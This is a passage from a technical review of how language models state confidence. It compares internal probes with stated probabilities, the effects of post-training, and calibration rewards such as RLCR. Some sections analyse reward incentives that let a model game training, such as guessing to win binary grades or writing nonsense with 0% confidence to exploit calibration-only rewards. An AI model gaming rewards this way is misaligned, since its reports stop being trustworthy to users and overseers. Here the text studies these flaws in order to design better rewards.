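The errors shrink by a factor of three to eleven. But the steered model repeats the probe's estimate, so a developer could print that estimate and skip the steering. The improvement confirms that the probe is well calibrated and that steering can make the model state a chosen number, but it does not show that the model has started to use its own estimate. The comparison also favours the probe, because its output was recalibrated and the original stated confidence was not. Recalibrating the stated confidence might have removed some of its error too.

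### The same probe, two kinds of loss

Sarfati and colleagues report AUROC, which measures ranking, as well as ECE, which measures calibration, so their results can separate poor ranking from probabilities that are too high or too low. Their main model, Eternis-Forecaster 8B, answers questions about future events using news articles in the prompt. They trained probes on the activations of this model and two general models from the GLM family, then compared the probes with each model's stated probability.

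| Model | AUROC, probe | AUROC, stated | ECE, probe | ECE, stated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eternis-Forecaster 8B | 0.756 | 0.758 | 0.044 | 0.093 |
| GLM-4.7-Flash | 0.768 | 0.669 | 0.054 | 0.287 |
| GLM-4.5-Air | 0.783 | 0.691 | 0.102 | 0.255 |

The forecasting model's stated probabilities separated right from wrong forecasts as well as the probe did, but they were too high. Forecasts stated at 93% came true 70% of the time, and those stated at 75% came true 44% of the time. Replacing each stated probability with the observed frequency would therefore remove much of the error without any access to activations. In the GLM models, stated confidence was miscalibrated and also lost some of the ranking of answers by how likely they were to be right.

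The size of that second loss is less certain than it appears in the table. The probes for the GLM models also drew on the written reasoning, which sometimes already contained the answer or a probability. After Sarfati and colleagues removed those cases, the probe's advantage in AUROC was 0.11 for GLM-4.5-Air and 0.055 for GLM-4.7-Flash, where the margin of error included zero.

Both methods did worse on news from other sources. On questions from Al Jazeera, the forecasting model's stated probabilities had an AUROC of only 0.587, and their ECE rose to 0.178. The probe's ECE tripled to 0.140, though it was still better calibrated than the stated probabilities.

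The probe's advantage was largest on competition mathematics. For Qwen3-8B, a probe trained on other mathematics problems and applied just before the final answer reached an AUROC of 0.894, compared with 0.752 for token probabilities. After the researchers trained the model to state calibrated confidence, the probe still discriminated better than any other measure, but recalibrated stated confidence had a slightly lower ECE than the probe (0.125 against 0.143).

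In the forecasting results, the probe may be detecting something other than the model's assessment of its answer. A probe applied at the end of the prompt, before any reasoning, already had an AUROC of about 0.76. Sarfati and colleagues infer that the model has mostly settled on its forecast by then, but the probe could also be detecting which questions are easy. The model was right 86% to 94% of the time when an article in the prompt mentioned the correct answer and 26% to 33% of the time when none did. Someone could therefore have made a decent guess at whether the model would succeed from the articles alone, by checking whether they contained a likely answer.

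### Question difficulty or self-knowledge

*Masked by Consensus* (Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues, 2026) tested whether probes detect something specific to a model by predicting one model's successes from another model's activations. If Llama's activations predict Gemma's correctness as well as Gemma's own do, the probe on Gemma is probably detecting something about the question that any capable model could detect. Kadavath and colleagues made a less systematic version of this comparison in 2022. The 2026 paper used Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen 2.5 7B and Gemma 2 9B, and took all activations at the end of the question.

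On the full sets of test questions, a model's own activations had no consistent advantage over the other model's. One reason is that the two models tend to succeed and fail on the same questions. Both were right or both were wrong on about 80% of factual questions and 75% of mathematics problems, so a signal that predicts Llama's success usually predicts Gemma's too.

Ashuach and colleagues then tested the probes, without retraining them, only on questions where one model was right and the other wrong. A model's own activations had an advantage of about 5% on factual questions in every combination they tried, but no advantage on mathematics. They suggest that success on factual questions depends on whether a particular model can retrieve the relevant memory, while the difficulty of a mathematics problem is much the same for all models.

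The 5% is an imperfect measure of self-knowledge. On these questions Llama is right exactly when Gemma is wrong, so anything in a probe that tracks Llama's success predicts Gemma's failure. This lowers the outside probe's score and makes the model's own probe look better by comparison. But it can only happen if activations contain information specific to one model, so the conclusion that such information exists still holds. The activations come from before the answer, so the test does not cover the evaluation that Kumaran and colleagues found just after it.

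Another way to hold difficulty fixed is to compare a right and a wrong answer to the same question. *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026) does this for a model that passes its activations through the same layers several times. Across different questions, adding activations to a predictor that already used token probabilities and question features raised its AUROC by about 0.05. Between two attempts at the same question, a probe predicted which would be right with an AUROC of 0.740, while token probabilities and question features were close to chance. The test had only 73 pairs, so the true AUROC could be anywhere from 0.64 to 0.83.

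Difficulty can't explain that result, but timing might. In 78% of the pairs in a second set, the correct attempt took longer to reach its final answer. The probe could be detecting that the model is about to stop early, which is a sign that the answer may be wrong but not quite an estimate of how likely it is to be right.

A probe can also take a shortcut by relying on the answer's wording. *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?* (2026) found that a simple predictor using ten features of the visible answer text matched or beat probes on activations when models wrote free text. To rule out this shortcut, the paper used a puzzle in which an ant moves around a grid and the model judges a proposed final position. Nothing in the proposal reveals whether it is right. On short paths, the model's output scores reached 0.59 and a probe reached 0.70, where 0.5 is guessing. On paths too long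 for the model to follow, they reached 0.54 and 0.58. So a probe can find information that the output doesn't show, but the gap appeared only where the model had managed part of the calculation.

For a user, it may not matter whether stated confidence reflects the question or the model's own knowledge. A model that lowered its stated confidence on every hard-looking question would be more helpful than one that always gave 95%. The difference matters when someone claims that a model "knows" it is wrong and doesn't say so. Much of what probes detect is information about the question, and the part specific to the model seems real on factual questions but small.

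### Probes on new tasks

*The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks* (2025) reports that a probe trained to detect correct answers on one task often fails on others, which is evidence against models having one general representation of being right. Probes trained on different tasks had dissimilar weights and relied on few of the same features. Combining several probes did not reliably solve the problem.

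Other results are more encouraging. In experiments on Llama 3.1 8B, *Probing the Geometry of Truth* (2025) found that probes trained on simple factual statements generally beat probes trained on the general-knowledge test itself. How well a probe transfers to other datasets also depends on the model. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) measures how far a probe beats the simple strategy of always predicting the more common outcome. For a Llama model, the advantage was 18.9 percentage points on the probe's own dataset and 15.2 on others. A Gemma probe had a useful advantage on its own dataset but on average did worse than the simple strategy on others.

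Bhandari, M R and colleagues (2026), in *Generalizable Probes for Detecting Factual Correctness in LLMs*, attribute some of these failures to shortcuts in the training data. If short answers in a trivia set are usually right, a probe can learn to recognise short answers, and it will fail on a set where length is unrelated to correctness. To prevent this, they show the model each answer followed by "True" or "False" and train the probe to predict whether that word is correct. They pair right answers with each word equally often, and do the same for wrong answers, so that neither answer length nor the added word predicts the label on its own.

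The new probes were trained on trivia questions with three models of two to three billion parameters and tested on two other datasets. They beat conventional probes in five of six cases. The largest gain was for Gemma 2 2B on questions about obscure subjects, where AUROC rose from 0.54 to 0.65. Across all six cases, the new probes scored between 0.57 and 0.74, which is above chance but too low to rely on a single reading.

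Bhandari and colleagues overstate their case when they say that their labels remove such shortcuts by construction. A probe can still combine length with the added word and learn that "True" is usually correct after a short answer and "False" after a long one. Their non-linear probes are well suited to learning such combinations. The conventional probes also read a different token, so the new labels may not explain the whole improvement. Still, the improvement shows that some earlier failures came from how researchers trained the probes, so a failed transfer doesn't prove that a model lacks a general signal.

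### Choosing a scale

The reporting format accounts for some of the gap between stated confidence and internal signals. Dai and Wang (2026), in *Beyond 0–100*, asked six models, including GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, for confidence on different numerical scales. On the usual scale from 0 to 100, no model used more than 28 of the 101 numbers, and each model's three most common numbers made up 78% to 92% of its reports. Gemini stated 100 on 68% of questions and was right on 79% of those. GPT-5.2 most often stated 95 and was right on 85% of those questions.

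Dai and Wang found that stated confidence separated right answers from wrong ones slightly better on a scale from 0 to 20 than on a scale from 0 to 100, and worst on a scale from 0 to 5. They measured this with meta-d′, which for GPT-5.2 was 1.68 on the 0–5 scale, 1.92 on the 0–20 scale and 1.84 on the 0–100 scale. Gemini's figures, in the same order, were 1.30, 1.52 and 1.42. Dai and Wang also report M-ratios, but they compute both parts of the ratio from right and wrong answers, the same mistake that led Cacioli to withdraw similar figures.

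Models adapted badly to unusual ranges. On a scale from 3 to 38, 58% to 68% of the models' reports were multiples of five, although fewer than a fifth of the numbers on that scale are. Up to 21% of a model's reports fell well outside the range. On a scale from 60 to 100, reports clustered even more tightly near the top, and meta-d′ fell to 1.38 for GPT-5.2 and 1.12 for Gemini.

Some of these differences may come from the way Dai and Wang scored the reports. They rescaled every report to between 0 and 1 and counted it as "high confidence" if it exceeded a cut-off of 0.9 or 0.95. On the 0–100 scale a report of 95 becomes 0.95, but on the 60–100 scale it becomes 0.875 and falls below both cut-offs. A model that wrote 95 on both scales would therefore appear less confident on the second. This matters less for Gemini, which mostly writes 100, but its score fell as well. AUROC needs no cut-off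 and would be a safer basis for choosing a scale. Until someone compares the scales using AUROC, the advantage of 0–20 is plausible but small, and much smaller than the differences between models.

### What "probably" means from task to task

Many users see a model's confidence only as a phrase such as "I think" or "it is likely". People disagree about what such phrases mean, but a model could still use them consistently in its own way. To test this, *Revisiting Epistemic Markers in Confidence Estimation* (Liu, Zong and colleagues, 2025) defined the meaning of a phrase as the share of answers containing it that are right. On one set of yes-or-no questions, GPT-4o used "fairly certain" in 31 answers and was right in 20 of them, so the phrase meant 65%.

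Researchers calculated what probability each confidence phrase corresponded to for seven models on seven datasets, then used these probabilities to predict accuracy on new questions. The average calibration error was 8.2 percentage points when the probabilities came from the same dataset as the new questions. With probabilities from a different dataset, it was 17.7 points, slightly worse than the 16.6 points for numbers that the models stated directly. A developer can therefore do well by translating a model's phrases into probabilities, provided the translation is based on questions similar to those the model will answer.

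Answers containing a given confidence phrase were more accurate on datasets where the model was more accurate overall, with a correlation above 0.7 for most of the models. This would be expected if the phrases carried very little information about whether an answer was right. Suppose a model writes "probably" in half its answers at random. Those answers would be about 90% accurate on a dataset where the model gets 90% right, and about 50% accurate where it gets 50% right.

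*Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?* uses an internal signal instead of accuracy to measure what a model's uncertainty phrases mean. It defines a phrase's meaning as the average agreement among resampled answers when the model uses that phrase. Across 13 models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, and 11 datasets, these meanings predicted the internal signal with an average error of 0.08 to 0.16 within a dataset and 0.12 to 0.29 across datasets. So the relation between a phrase and the model's own uncertainty also changes between datasets, and not just because the model is wrong more often on harder questions.

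For most of these models, whether an answer contains a hedge is a more dependable sign of internal confidence than which hedge it contains. When phrases such as "certainly" and "perhaps" are ranked by internal confidence, their order seems much steadier across datasets than their values, partly because the rankings count sentences with no hedge as another phrase. With those sentences included, the rank correlation between datasets was at least 0.68 for most of the models. Without them, it fell from 0.86 to 0.39 for Gemini 2.5 Flash and from 0.88 to 0.27 for Qwen3-32B, although it hardly changed for the much smaller Qwen3-1.7B. Liu, Zong and colleagues had found an average correlation of 0.21 when they ranked phrases by accuracy.

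## How training strengthens or weakens the link

Developers rarely train a model to state its confidence well. Its stated confidence changes mostly as a side effect of training for other goals, and that training can improve the model's answers while making its stated confidence less informative.

### Why pretraining calibrates probabilities

The pretraining penalty is lowest when a model's probabilities equal the real frequencies, but no model gets that far, because it would have to reproduce the whole distribution of human text. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, explain why a model can be calibrated long before then. Let $A$ be the set of all texts to which the model gives a probability above some threshold. Suppose these texts make up 70% of what the model generates but only 60% of real text. Now multiply the model's probability for every text in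 $A$ by a factor $s$, and rescale so that all the probabilities still add up to one. At $s = 1$, the slope of the average penalty $L$ is

$$\left.\frac{dL}{ds}\right|_{s=1} = \hat{p}(A) - p(A)$$

where $\hat{p}(A)$ is the model's share and $p(A)$ the real one. Here the slope is 0.1, so making $s$ slightly smaller reduces the penalty. Training moves downhill in small steps, so it should remove the mismatch if the model is flexible enough to make such a simple adjustment. This is a weaker property than a low ECE, because the argument covers only one threshold. It also doesn't require knowledge, since a model that gives every text the same probability passes the test too.

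The best-known evidence is a pair of histograms that OpenAI published in 2023 and that Kalai and colleagues reprint, based on GPT-4's performance on questions with four options. Before reinforcement learning, the probability GPT-4 gave to an option closely matched how often that option was right. Afterwards, the match was much looser.

Some of this loss occurs because developers train models to invent fewer facts. A calibrated text predictor must sometimes invent them. If a fifth of the birthdays in the training text appear only once, Kalai and colleagues expect a pretrained model to get at least a fifth of birthdays wrong. *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023) had already noted that post-training reduces such inventions but worsens calibration. This trade-off applies to the probabilities a model assigns to texts, so a post-trained model could still guess a birthday and state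 a confidence of 1%.

The GPT-4 histograms also show answer probabilities, not stated confidence. Tian and colleagues found in the same year that the confidence ChatGPT and GPT-4 stated was often better calibrated than the probabilities estimated from their sampled answers, which suggests that RLHF had harmed the calibration of the probabilities more than that of the stated confidence.

### Rewards for sounding sure and for guessing

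RLHF usually relies on a reward model, a second network that predicts which responses people will prefer. If people prefer confident wording, the reward model learns to score it higher whether or not the answer is right, and the language model learns to write that way. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) lists this among the causes of overconfidence. The mechanism is plausible, but that doesn't tell us how much of the overconfidence in current models it causes.

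Kalai and colleagues blame the way developers grade models. If a right answer earns one point and everything else earns nothing, a guess with a 10% chance of being right is worth 0.1 points on average and "I don't know" is worth zero, so guessing is always the better strategy. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks they checked grade this way. On the tenth, WildBench, a language model grades responses from 1 to 10, but "I don't know" may still score lower than a fair response that contains a made-up claim. They conclude that extra tests for hallucination will do little good while the main leaderboards penalise abstention.

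Right-or-wrong grading explains why models so rarely say "I don't know" better than it explains why they state 95% confidence. A grader that checks only the answer gives a guess the same mark whether the model labels it 20% or 99%, so something else must raise the stated number.

The remedy that Kalai and colleagues propose is to print a confidence threshold $t$ in each question and deduct $t/(1-t)$ points for a wrong answer. For an answer with a chance $p$ of being right, the expected score is

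$$p - (1-p)\,\frac{t}{1-t} = \frac{p-t}{1-t}$$

which is above zero exactly when $p$ is above $t$. At a threshold of 50% an error costs one point, and at 90% it costs nine.

Researchers have tried to use this rule as a training reward, and the first attempt produced a model that ignored the threshold. *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (He, He and colleagues, 2026) traced the failure to GRPO, a common reinforcement learning algorithm. GRPO samples a group of responses to each question, subtracts the group's average reward from each reward and divides by the group's standard deviation. Suppose half of a group abstains and half answers wrongly. After the division, each abstention scores +1 and each error −1, whether the penalty for an error was nine points or a ninth of a point, so the threshold no longer affects the training signal.

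He and colleagues dropped the division and scaled down the rewards at high thresholds, where the penalties would otherwise outweigh everything else. They then trained a four-billion-parameter Qwen model. When they raised the threshold from 0.1 to 0.9, the model's abstention rate rose from about 19% to 49%, and its accuracy on the questions it answered rose from about 68% to 81%. The model had learned to be more cautious at higher thresholds, but its accuracy still fell short of the 90% threshold.

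### Reinforcement learning on correctness alone

Reasoning models get much of their skill from reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, which usually rewards an answer only for being correct. *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence* (Ma, Wen and colleagues, 2026) used GRPO to train Qwen3-8B this way on mathematics problems and measured its confidence on AIME 2024, a mathematics competition. Average confidence rose from about 0.88 to above 0.98. Overconfidence, measured as expected calibration error counting only the bins where confidence exceeds accuracy, rose from 0.312 to 0.362.

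Those last two figures are identical to those Ma and colleagues give for token probabilities over five mathematics tests, so the rise seems to concern an internal signal. The AUROC of Qwen's stated confidence, however, fell from 0.609 to 0.532. Its ECE improved from 0.435 to 0.372 because accuracy rose from 46.4% to 57.4%. Always claiming certainty would have given an ECE of 0.536 before training and 0.426 after. Qwen's ECE was about 0.10 lower than that before training, but only 0.05 lower after.

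The reward allows this outcome but doesn't require it. On the training questions, an optimal model answers correctly every time, so a probability near 1 is justified. On new questions, the same concentrated probability can fall on a wrong answer. A model that divides its probability among several correct responses gets the same reward as one that always gives the same correct response, so Ma and colleagues are wrong to state, as a formal result, that every optimal model puts all its probability on a single response. How far the probabilities concentrate must depend on the algorithm as well as the reward.

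Training on correctness alone usually worsens the calibration of stated confidence most on questions unlike the training questions. *Beyond Binary Rewards* (Damani, Puri and colleagues, 2025) reports this pattern for Qwen2.5-7B, and *RL-ARC* (Lee and Lee, 2026) and *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (Wang, Luo and colleagues, 2026) report it for Qwen3-8B. *Beyond Verbalized Confidence* (Fan, Gao and colleagues, 2026) reports the exception. The table gives the ECE of stated confidence before and after this training.

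| Source and training questions | Similar questions | Other questions |
|---|---|---|
| Damani and colleagues, questions on several passages | 0.53 → 0.37 | 0.40 → 0.46 |
| Damani and colleagues, mathematics | 0.39 → 0.26 | 0.45 → 0.49 |
| Lee and Lee, mathematics | 0.42 → 0.32 | 0.34 → 0.48 |
| Wang and colleagues, mathematics | 0.34 → 0.32 | 0.47 → 0.52 |
| Fan and colleagues, mathematics | 0.47 → 0.20 | 0.42 → 0.32 |
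| Fan and colleagues, code | 0.42 → 0.18 | 0.47 → 0.34 |

In the first four rows, calibration improved on questions like the training questions, where accuracy rose by about 5 to 23 points. On other questions it worsened, even in the second row, where accuracy rose by almost 5 points. In the last two rows, the "other questions" are code for the model trained on mathematics and mathematics for the model trained on code. Mathematics is closer to code than to trivia, which may explain why these rows are an exception. Reinforcement learning on correctness therefore does not always harm stated confidence. It does not directly train stated confidence, and its effect differs between kinds of questions.

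### A reward for honest numbers

The most direct remedy is to include the model's stated confidence in the reward. Damani and colleagues do this with reinforcement learning with calibration rewards (RLCR). The model writes its reasoning, an answer, an analysis of what could be wrong and a confidence $q$. Its reward is the outcome (1 if the answer is correct, 0 if not) minus the Brier penalty, which is the squared difference between $q$ and the outcome.

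Suppose the answer has a true chance $p$ of being right. With probability $p$ the model earns $1-(1-q)^2$, and with probability $1-p$ it earns $-q^2$. The expected reward is

$$E[R] = p - p(1-q)^2 - (1-p)\,q^2$$

Its derivative with respect to $q$ is $2(p-q)$, so the reward peaks at $q = p$, where it equals $p^2$. Multiplying out the brackets gives a form that is easier to read:

$$E[R] = p^2 - (q-p)^2$$

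The first term rewards accuracy. Because $p^2$ grows with $p$, a model that reports its confidence honestly does best by choosing the answer most likely to be right. The second term penalizes misreporting. If an answer has a 60% chance of being right, stating 60% gives an average reward of 0.36, while stating 95% gives 0.24.

Without the point for correctness, a model that honestly reports its probability $p$ of being right has an expected reward of $-p(1-p)$, which is zero whether the answer is certainly right or certainly wrong. The model could then earn a perfect score by writing nonsense and stating 0% confidence. Damani and colleagues point out that earlier methods trained on calibration alone had this loophole. If a correct answer is worth $\lambda$ points, the expected reward is $\lambda p - p(1-p)$, which rises with $p$ over the whole range only if $\lambda$ is at least 1, the value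 RLCR uses.

A logarithmic penalty also rewards honest numbers, but no weight on correctness makes it safe. An honest model then expects

$$\lambda p + p\log p + (1-p)\log(1-p)$$

The slope of this expression is $\lambda + \log\frac{p}{1-p}$, which falls without limit as $p$ approaches zero. With $\lambda = 1$, an honest attempt with a 20% chance of success has an expected reward of −0.30, whereas a deliberate error with 0% confidence gets zero. An honest attempt needs about a 65% chance of success to beat the deliberate error. A larger $\lambda$ shrinks the range of $p$ where a deliberate error scores higher but never removes it. The Brier penalty avoids this because it can't exceed 1.

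The RLCR reward has a weakness too, because it gives the model little incentive to improve on questions it nearly always gets wrong, which are often the ones developers most want it to learn. Raising the chance of success from 0 to 10% adds 0.1 to a reward for correctness alone but only 0.01 to RLCR's $p^2$.

Damani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on 20,000 questions that came with several paragraphs of text. They had removed one or both of the paragraphs needed for the answer from two thirds of the questions, so the model often had a visible reason for doubt. On similar test questions, the ECE of its stated confidence was 0.03, compared with 0.37 after training on correctness alone. Accuracy was 62.1%, compared with 63.0%. Stated confidence also ranked answers better, with an AUROC of 0.69 instead of 0.50. This was almost as good as the answer probability in the model trained on correctness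 alone, an internal signal with an AUROC of 0.72.

On six other sets of questions, RLCR had an ECE of 0.21, compared with 0.46 for training on correctness and 0.40 for the untrained model. This is a large improvement, but an average gap of 21 points between confidence and accuracy is still too high to take the stated numbers at face value. When the model gave incompatible answers to the same question across samples, its confidences in them added up to about 100% on the familiar questions and more than 100% on the others.

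The improvement in calibration came mostly from the reward. Asking the model trained on correctness to analyse its uncertainty before giving a number reduced its ECE only from 0.37 to 0.34. The RLCR model had an ECE of 0.09 even without the analysis.

### Accuracy and the design of the reward

Ma and colleagues argue that RLCR lowers accuracy as it improves calibration. The responses a model is more confident in tend to be correct more often, so an overconfident model can lower its average confidence on a question by producing fewer of them. This is consistent with the derivation above, which concerns the best possible model, not how a model changes during training.

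The measured loss of accuracy is small and inconsistent. Ma and colleagues report 32.8% accuracy on AIME 2024 for RLCR and 40.0% for training for correctness alone, but that competition has only 30 problems, so the gap is about two problems. Over their five mathematics tests, accuracy was 56.5% for RLCR and 57.4% for correctness alone. Fan and colleagues found a loss of 2.4 points in mathematics, and Lee and Lee found a loss of 0.6, while Wang and colleagues found that RLCR was 1.2 points more accurate.

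To avoid the conflict, Ma and colleagues' method, DCPO, rewards the reasoning and answer for correctness and the confidence tokens separately for calibration. The target for the stated confidence is a mixture of whether this answer was right and the share of the model's answers to the same question that were right. Ma and colleagues report that DCPO had higher accuracy than RLCR and a lower average ECE (0.128 against 0.139). When Fan and colleagues repeated the comparison in mathematics, DCPO was again more accurate (72.2% against 68.2%) but worse calibrated (0.217 against 0.159).

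Part of the reason may be that DCPO scores the stated number by its absolute gap from the target instead of the squared gap. If the target were only whether the answer is right, a model with chance $p$ of being right that states confidence $q$ would have an expected penalty of $p(1-q) + (1-p)q$. This is linear in $q$, so the best report is 100% whenever $p$ is above one half and 0% whenever it is below. Mixing in the group's success rate makes the best reports less extreme, but the reward still doesn't require the model to distinguish a 60% chance from a 90% chance on the same question.

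Lee and Lee add a second number, the model's confidence in its reasoning. When the answer is right, the model loses reward for any gap between the two confidences, and when it is wrong, for any confidence in the reasoning. Their method had about the same ECE as RLCR on mathematics (0.15 against 0.16) and a lower one on other questions (0.17 against 0.22). But the extra terms mean that honesty no longer pays best. If both have a weight of 1, a model with a chance $p$ of being right maximises its reward by stating

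$$q = \frac{p}{1 + p(1-p)}$$

so at a true chance of 50% it should state 40%. Models tend to be overconfident on unfamiliar questions, and a built-in push towards caution could improve ECE there without any better judgement of individual answers. The higher AUROC that Lee and Lee report on those questions, 0.69 against 0.66, suggests at most a small improvement in judgement.

### Learning only from the numbers a model already uses

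Reinforcement learning can reward only what the model produces. Wang and colleagues sampled ten responses per question from three open models and found that fewer than 5% of the responses had a stated confidence below 50%. Stated confidence was high even for wrong answers. If a model never states 30% confidence, training can't reinforce that response, even when it would have received a higher reward.

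They make this precise by treating the stated number as a choice among fixed values. If the model states value $i$ with probability $\pi_i$, and that value has an expected reward $u_i$, the training signal for the logit of that value is

$$\frac{\partial J}{\partial \eta_i} = \pi_i\,(u_i - J)$$

where $\eta_i$ is the logit and $J$ is the average reward over all the values. The factor $\pi_i$ causes the trouble. Take a question on which the model has a 30% chance of being right, and suppose it states 95% in 99 responses out of 100 and 30% in the other one. The signal in favour of 30% is then about 0.004. If it stated the two values equally often, the signal would be about 25 times as strong.

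When Wang and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B with RLCR, the model kept using a narrow range of confidence scores, and its ECE fell during training while its AUROC did not rise. From an easier mathematics test to a harder one, accuracy fell by 39.1% but average confidence fell by only 9.7%. In their final results, however, RLCR had an average AUROC of 0.82 on mathematics, compared with 0.72 for the untrained model. RLCR can evidently improve the ranking of answers, even from a poor starting point.

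Their solution is to widen the range before reinforcement learning starts. They sample 50 responses to each question and give each response a target confidence halfway between the question's success rate and the response's own correctness. They then fine-tune the model on equal numbers of examples for every target value. They train it on the confidence in every response but on the reasoning only in correct ones, so that it doesn't learn to imitate mistakes. With this preparation, RLCR's ECE fell from 0.145 to 0.086 on mathematics and from 0.312 to 0.182 on other questions, and AUROC rose by 0.04 and 0.02. It also reduced average ECE and raised average AUROC for all five reinforcement learning methods they tried. Fine-tuning alone lowered AUROC on the other questions from 0.66 to 0.61.

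Fan and colleagues propose averaging over the possible digits of a confidence score instead of sampling one number as text. They found that even models trained for calibration used the equivalent of fewer than ten equally common confidence values. Before generating a number, a model assigns probabilities to all the possible digits, and sampling a single number discards some of that information. In mathematics, averaging raised AUROC from 0.775 to 0.864 for the model trained on correctness alone, without further training.

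One alternative to RLCR reserves two tokens, one for high confidence and one for low, and computes confidence from the difference between their logits. Because this number changes smoothly with the model's weights, training can adjust it directly instead of relying on the model to sample a better value. In one training run, the method reached an ECE of 0.094 and an AUROC of 0.933 in mathematics, compared with averages of 0.159 and 0.831 for RLCR. The drawback is that someone who sees only the model's text can't get this number by asking, because it is an internal signal that a developer would have to display.

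### What calibration training teaches

A model can lower its calibration error by learning to detect its own uncertainty or by learning which kinds of questions it tends to get wrong. Yax, Palminteri and Oudeyer (2026), in *LLMs Learn different forms of metacognition*, separated the two in ten open models. They fine-tuned each model, together with a probe, to read a multiple-choice question and predict the probability the model would assign to the correct option. The questions covered science, medicine and arithmetic, and the test questions came from categories absent from training.

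Before training, the models' stated confidence had a correlation of 0.04 with accuracy. After training, the probe's estimate had a correlation of 0.73. The comparison mixes two changes, because the first number is a statement in words and the second comes from activations. The more interesting result concerns what the trained estimate follows. Yax and colleagues compared it with accuracy and also with consistency, defined as

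$$\text{consistency} = 1 - \frac{H}{\log M}$$

where $H$ is the entropy of the model's probabilities over the $M$ options. Consistency is 1 when the model puts everything on one option, whether or not that option is right.

On medical questions, the estimate for Qwen3.5-9B correlated more strongly with consistency (0.94) than with accuracy (0.81). It was far too high on questions where the model reliably chose the same wrong option. On arithmetic, the estimate correlated more strongly with accuracy (0.99) than with consistency (0.84), because the test category closely resembled the training categories. When Yax and colleagues took models trained on arithmetic and tested them on science or medicine, the estimates followed consistency again. Across all the test questions, the further a question was from the training data, the more closely the estimate followed consistency rather than accuracy.

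They interpret this as two kinds of knowledge. Consistency is a property of the model's own state that exists for any question, so a model learns to use it early in training and can apply it on any topic. But the model has to learn how accurate it is on a particular topic from its record, much as an outside observer would, and that record is of little use for judging its accuracy on other topics.

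A model that can't tell a misconception from a fact can reasonably base its stated confidence on how consistent its answers are. Suppose that on unfamiliar topics it gives nearly all its probability to one option, and that such answers are right 80% of the time. Stating 0.8 for every one of these answers minimizes the expected squared error. The model is then well calibrated on the whole set, but its stated confidence is the same for right and wrong answers. A model can therefore have a low expected calibration error (ECE) after calibration training and still fail to flag the mistakes that users are least likely to notice.

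These results come from small models that answered without reasoning, and the fine-tuned copies could no longer answer questions. An RLCR model writes an answer, reasons about what might be wrong with it, and then rates it, which could in principle catch some confident errors. Testing this would require reporting the model's confidence separately for errors it makes in every sample.

### Distilling repeated samples into one number

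Measuring uncertainty by repeated sampling takes a lot of compute, so it would be useful to train a model to state the result in a single response. Cacioli (2026) tried this with Gemma 3 4B in a preregistered study, *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence*. Before training, the model stated near-maximum confidence on 97.7% of trivia questions, with an AUROC of 0.554. Cacioli sampled ten answers to each of 2,000 training questions and used the number of correct answers to set a confidence target, from 5% for none to 95% for all ten. The model then learned to write its most common answer followed by that target.

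The registered plan kept only the 1,107 questions on which the most common answer was correct, to avoid teaching the model wrong answers. The plan failed, with AUROC falling to 0.509 and accuracy falling from 57.2% to 49.6%. Removing the questions the model got wrong also removed nearly all the low confidence targets, so the model could minimise its training penalty by writing 95% every time.

In an unplanned follow-up, Cacioli dropped the filter and trained on all 2,000 questions. AUROC rose to 0.774, higher than the 0.701 for the entropy of the answer's first token. A control model trained on the same answers with shuffled targets stayed at 0.501, so the gain came from the targets, not from practice with the format. On general-knowledge questions that weren't in the training data, AUROC reached only 0.616.

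The rescued model states only two confidence levels. It stated 5% on 494 questions and was right on 22.3% of them, and it stated 95% on 498 and was right on 77.1%. Replacing these levels with 22% and 77% would make it well calibrated on similar questions. Its accuracy was 49.7%, almost the same as with the filter, so training on wrong answers doesn't seem to explain the loss of accuracy.

Cacioli describes the result as compressing agreement between samples into words, and compares the 0.774 with an AUROC of 0.999 for the ten samples themselves. But the targets count correct samples, which requires the answer key, so the model learned to predict its own success. Resampling in deployment could not reach 0.999, because agreement alone misses any error that the model makes every time.

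Li, He and colleagues (2026), in *From Sampling to Cognition*, also object to using the success rate alone as a target, because it can't distinguish confusion from a firm belief in something false. A model that gives ten different wrong answers has the same success rate as one that repeats a single wrong answer ten times. Their target therefore also includes how varied the wrong answers are and how often the model declines to answer. They report better calibration on six sets of questions, some unlike the training data, without reducing the model's ability to answer.

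## Confidence during long reasoning and agent tasks

When a model rates its confidence in a short answer, the answer is complete and the rating applies to a single claim. But in longer tasks, a model may write twenty steps of algebra before it reaches an answer, and an agent (a model that works through a task using tools such as a search engine or a command line) may take dozens of actions. Developers would like a confidence rating after every step, so that the agent can go back, or a person can step in, as soon as something goes wrong.

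Such a rating can mean that the latest step is right, that every step so far is right, or that the task will end in success. Each meaning has its own expected curve. Let $c_i$ be the chance that step $i$ is right if all the earlier steps are. The chance that the first $k$ steps are all right is

$$g_k = c_1 \times c_2 \times \dots \times c_k$$

If a task has six independent steps and each is 95% likely to be correct, the chance that all six are correct is about 74%. A model's stated confidence that all its work so far is correct should therefore fall slowly even when it makes no mistakes. If the model makes an error, its confidence should drop further, to the extent that it can detect the error, and stay low until it repairs the error.

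An agent's chance of eventual success can recover, because the agent can abandon a bad idea and try another. Averaged over many tasks, its estimates of that chance should stay level and equal the success rate. If the average predictably falls as the work goes on, either the early estimates were too high or the late ones are too low. Individual estimates should still change, rising in runs that will succeed and falling in runs that will fail.

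### Ratings at the first error

*Language Models Steer on Injected Uncertainty Tokens, but Fail to Self-Monitor* (Theron, 2026) tested whether a model's stated confidence drops when an error enters its reasoning. Four open models with 7 to 15 billion parameters solved mathematics problems in numbered steps. After each step, they gave two confidence percentages, one for that step and one, the on-track rating, for all the steps so far. Theron kept only problems that a model solved on some attempts and failed on others, so no problem was simply beyond the model's ability.

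Claude Opus 5.5 then located the first wrong step in 2,017 attempts. It had a reference solution but could not see the ratings. On 100 flawed solutions whose errors people had already located, it chose exactly the right step 85 times.

| Model | On-track rating at first error | Average in error-free solutions | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 95.1% | 95.5% | 0.537 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 97.2% | 99.3% | 0.561 |
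| Mistral 7B | 99.2% | 99.8% | 0.525 |
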